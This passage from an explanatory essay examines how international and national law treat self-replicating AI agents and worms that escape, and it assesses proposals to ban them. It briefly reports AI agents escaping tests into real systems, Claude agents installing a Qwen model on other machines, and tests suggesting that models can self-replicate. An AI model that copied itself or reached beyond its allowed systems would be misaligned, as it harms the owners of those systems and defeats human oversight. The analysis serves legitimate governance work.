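The rule of non-intervention is narrower. The International Court of Justice explained in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that the rule prohibits coercion in matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system. A state would probably break this rule if it used a worm to shut down another country's banks until the government there changed a policy, but it would not break the rule if the worm reached those banks by accident, because nobody would be trying to coerce the government.

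Due diligence concerns harm that a state does not cause itself. In 1949 the same court held in the Corfu Channel case that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Some governments consider this duty binding in cyberspace, while others regard it as a voluntary standard.

In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly then called on all states to follow them. Under these norms, states should not knowingly allow others to use digital technology to commit internationally wrongful acts from their territory, and should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. They should also respond to requests for help when an attack hits another country's critical infrastructure, and try to prevent the spread of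 malicious tools. The words "knowingly" and "intentionally" exclude most accidents, at least until someone informs the government.

### What if the system escapes by accident?

The applicable law depends first on whose system it was. If a self-copying agent escapes from a military laboratory in peacetime and disables computers abroad, the state is responsible for what its armed forces did. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility do not make intent a general requirement, so the state could have violated another country's sovereignty by mistake. It could plead *force majeure*, meaning an event beyond its control that made compliance impossible, but this would be difficult if it had built the agent to spread and then failed to contain it. The accident should not count as the start of an armed conflict, because the ICRC's definition of armed conflict excludes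 mistakes.

If an agent escapes from a company's test, the company's home state is usually not responsible. A private company's acts count as the state's only in special cases, such as when the company was following the state's instructions or the state later adopted the acts as its own. A test the company designed and ran for itself, like those in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered real systems in 2026, would not normally qualify. Under the principle of due diligence, the home state might have to act once it knew of the escape, though governments that consider due diligence voluntary would deny that obligation.

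National law then matters more, but criminal law often requires intent as well. The closest precedent is the case of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who released the first well-known internet worm in 1988. He apparently did not mean to cause damage, but the worm copied itself far faster than he expected and crashed thousands of computers. An American appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he intended to access the computers without authorisation, not that he intended to cause damage. This reasoning would not easily extend to engineers who thought their agents were in a closed test, because they did not intend any outside access. A civil claim for negligence seems more promising, since the victim would need to show only that the company had been careless and had caused the harm.

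States have dealt with accidents more directly for some other technologies than for escaped software, which has no treaty comparable to the one on space objects. Under that 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault and even if the launch was private. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

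### Proposals for a specific ban

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing proposing red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Another would rule out systems that can autonomously carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks.

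The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers' suggestions include bans on AI that can replicate itself without human authorisation, AI that nobody can immediately shut down, and the uncontrolled release of cyber-offensive agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. As of November 2026, governments do not seem to have reached such an agreement. In the week of the launch, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

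The two proposals could cover military systems, but neither would clearly stop a state from using a self-copying weapon. The Beijing statement applies to every AI system and does not mention armed forces. It relies partly on registering powerful models with national governments, which would then have to police their own militaries. The organisers of the 2025 call expressly suggest limits on lethal autonomous weapons. But a general who orders the release of a self-copying agent has given human authorisation, so a ban on unauthorised replication would not apply. Governments might also exempt their armed forces, as the EU's AI Act does for AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

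Self-replication is also hard to define. A broad definition could cover cloud services that routinely start extra copies of an AI model when demand rises, and agents that start other agents to share their work. A ban on the *ability* to replicate would be even broader, because Palisade's tests suggest that several existing models already have it. Such a ban might also prevent safety researchers from studying the risk. A definition that requires an exact copy, or a system of similar ability, would miss the case in which Claude agents installed a weaker Qwen model on other machines. A ban on self-replicating AI would also not cover worms without AI, such as NotPetya.

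Verification may be the harder problem. A state can store a cyber agent on an ordinary drive and test it on ordinary computers, so inspectors could not count cyber agents the way they count missiles. Monitoring large data centres might reveal who is training the most powerful models, but the Toronto worm used an openly available model that fits on one GPU. Without verification, states could break a treaty in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

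A ban on certain uses would be easier to check than a ban on abilities. For example, states could agree not to release any self-copying weapon outside a closed network unless fixed code limits the total number of copies and how long each one lasts. This rule would cover worms with and without AI, and human authorisation would not exempt a weapon. Analysts could look for the limits in captured copies, as they did with Stuxnet, though they might not be able to see what an agent's model was doing on the attacker's servers. They would still have to prove which state had released the weapon.
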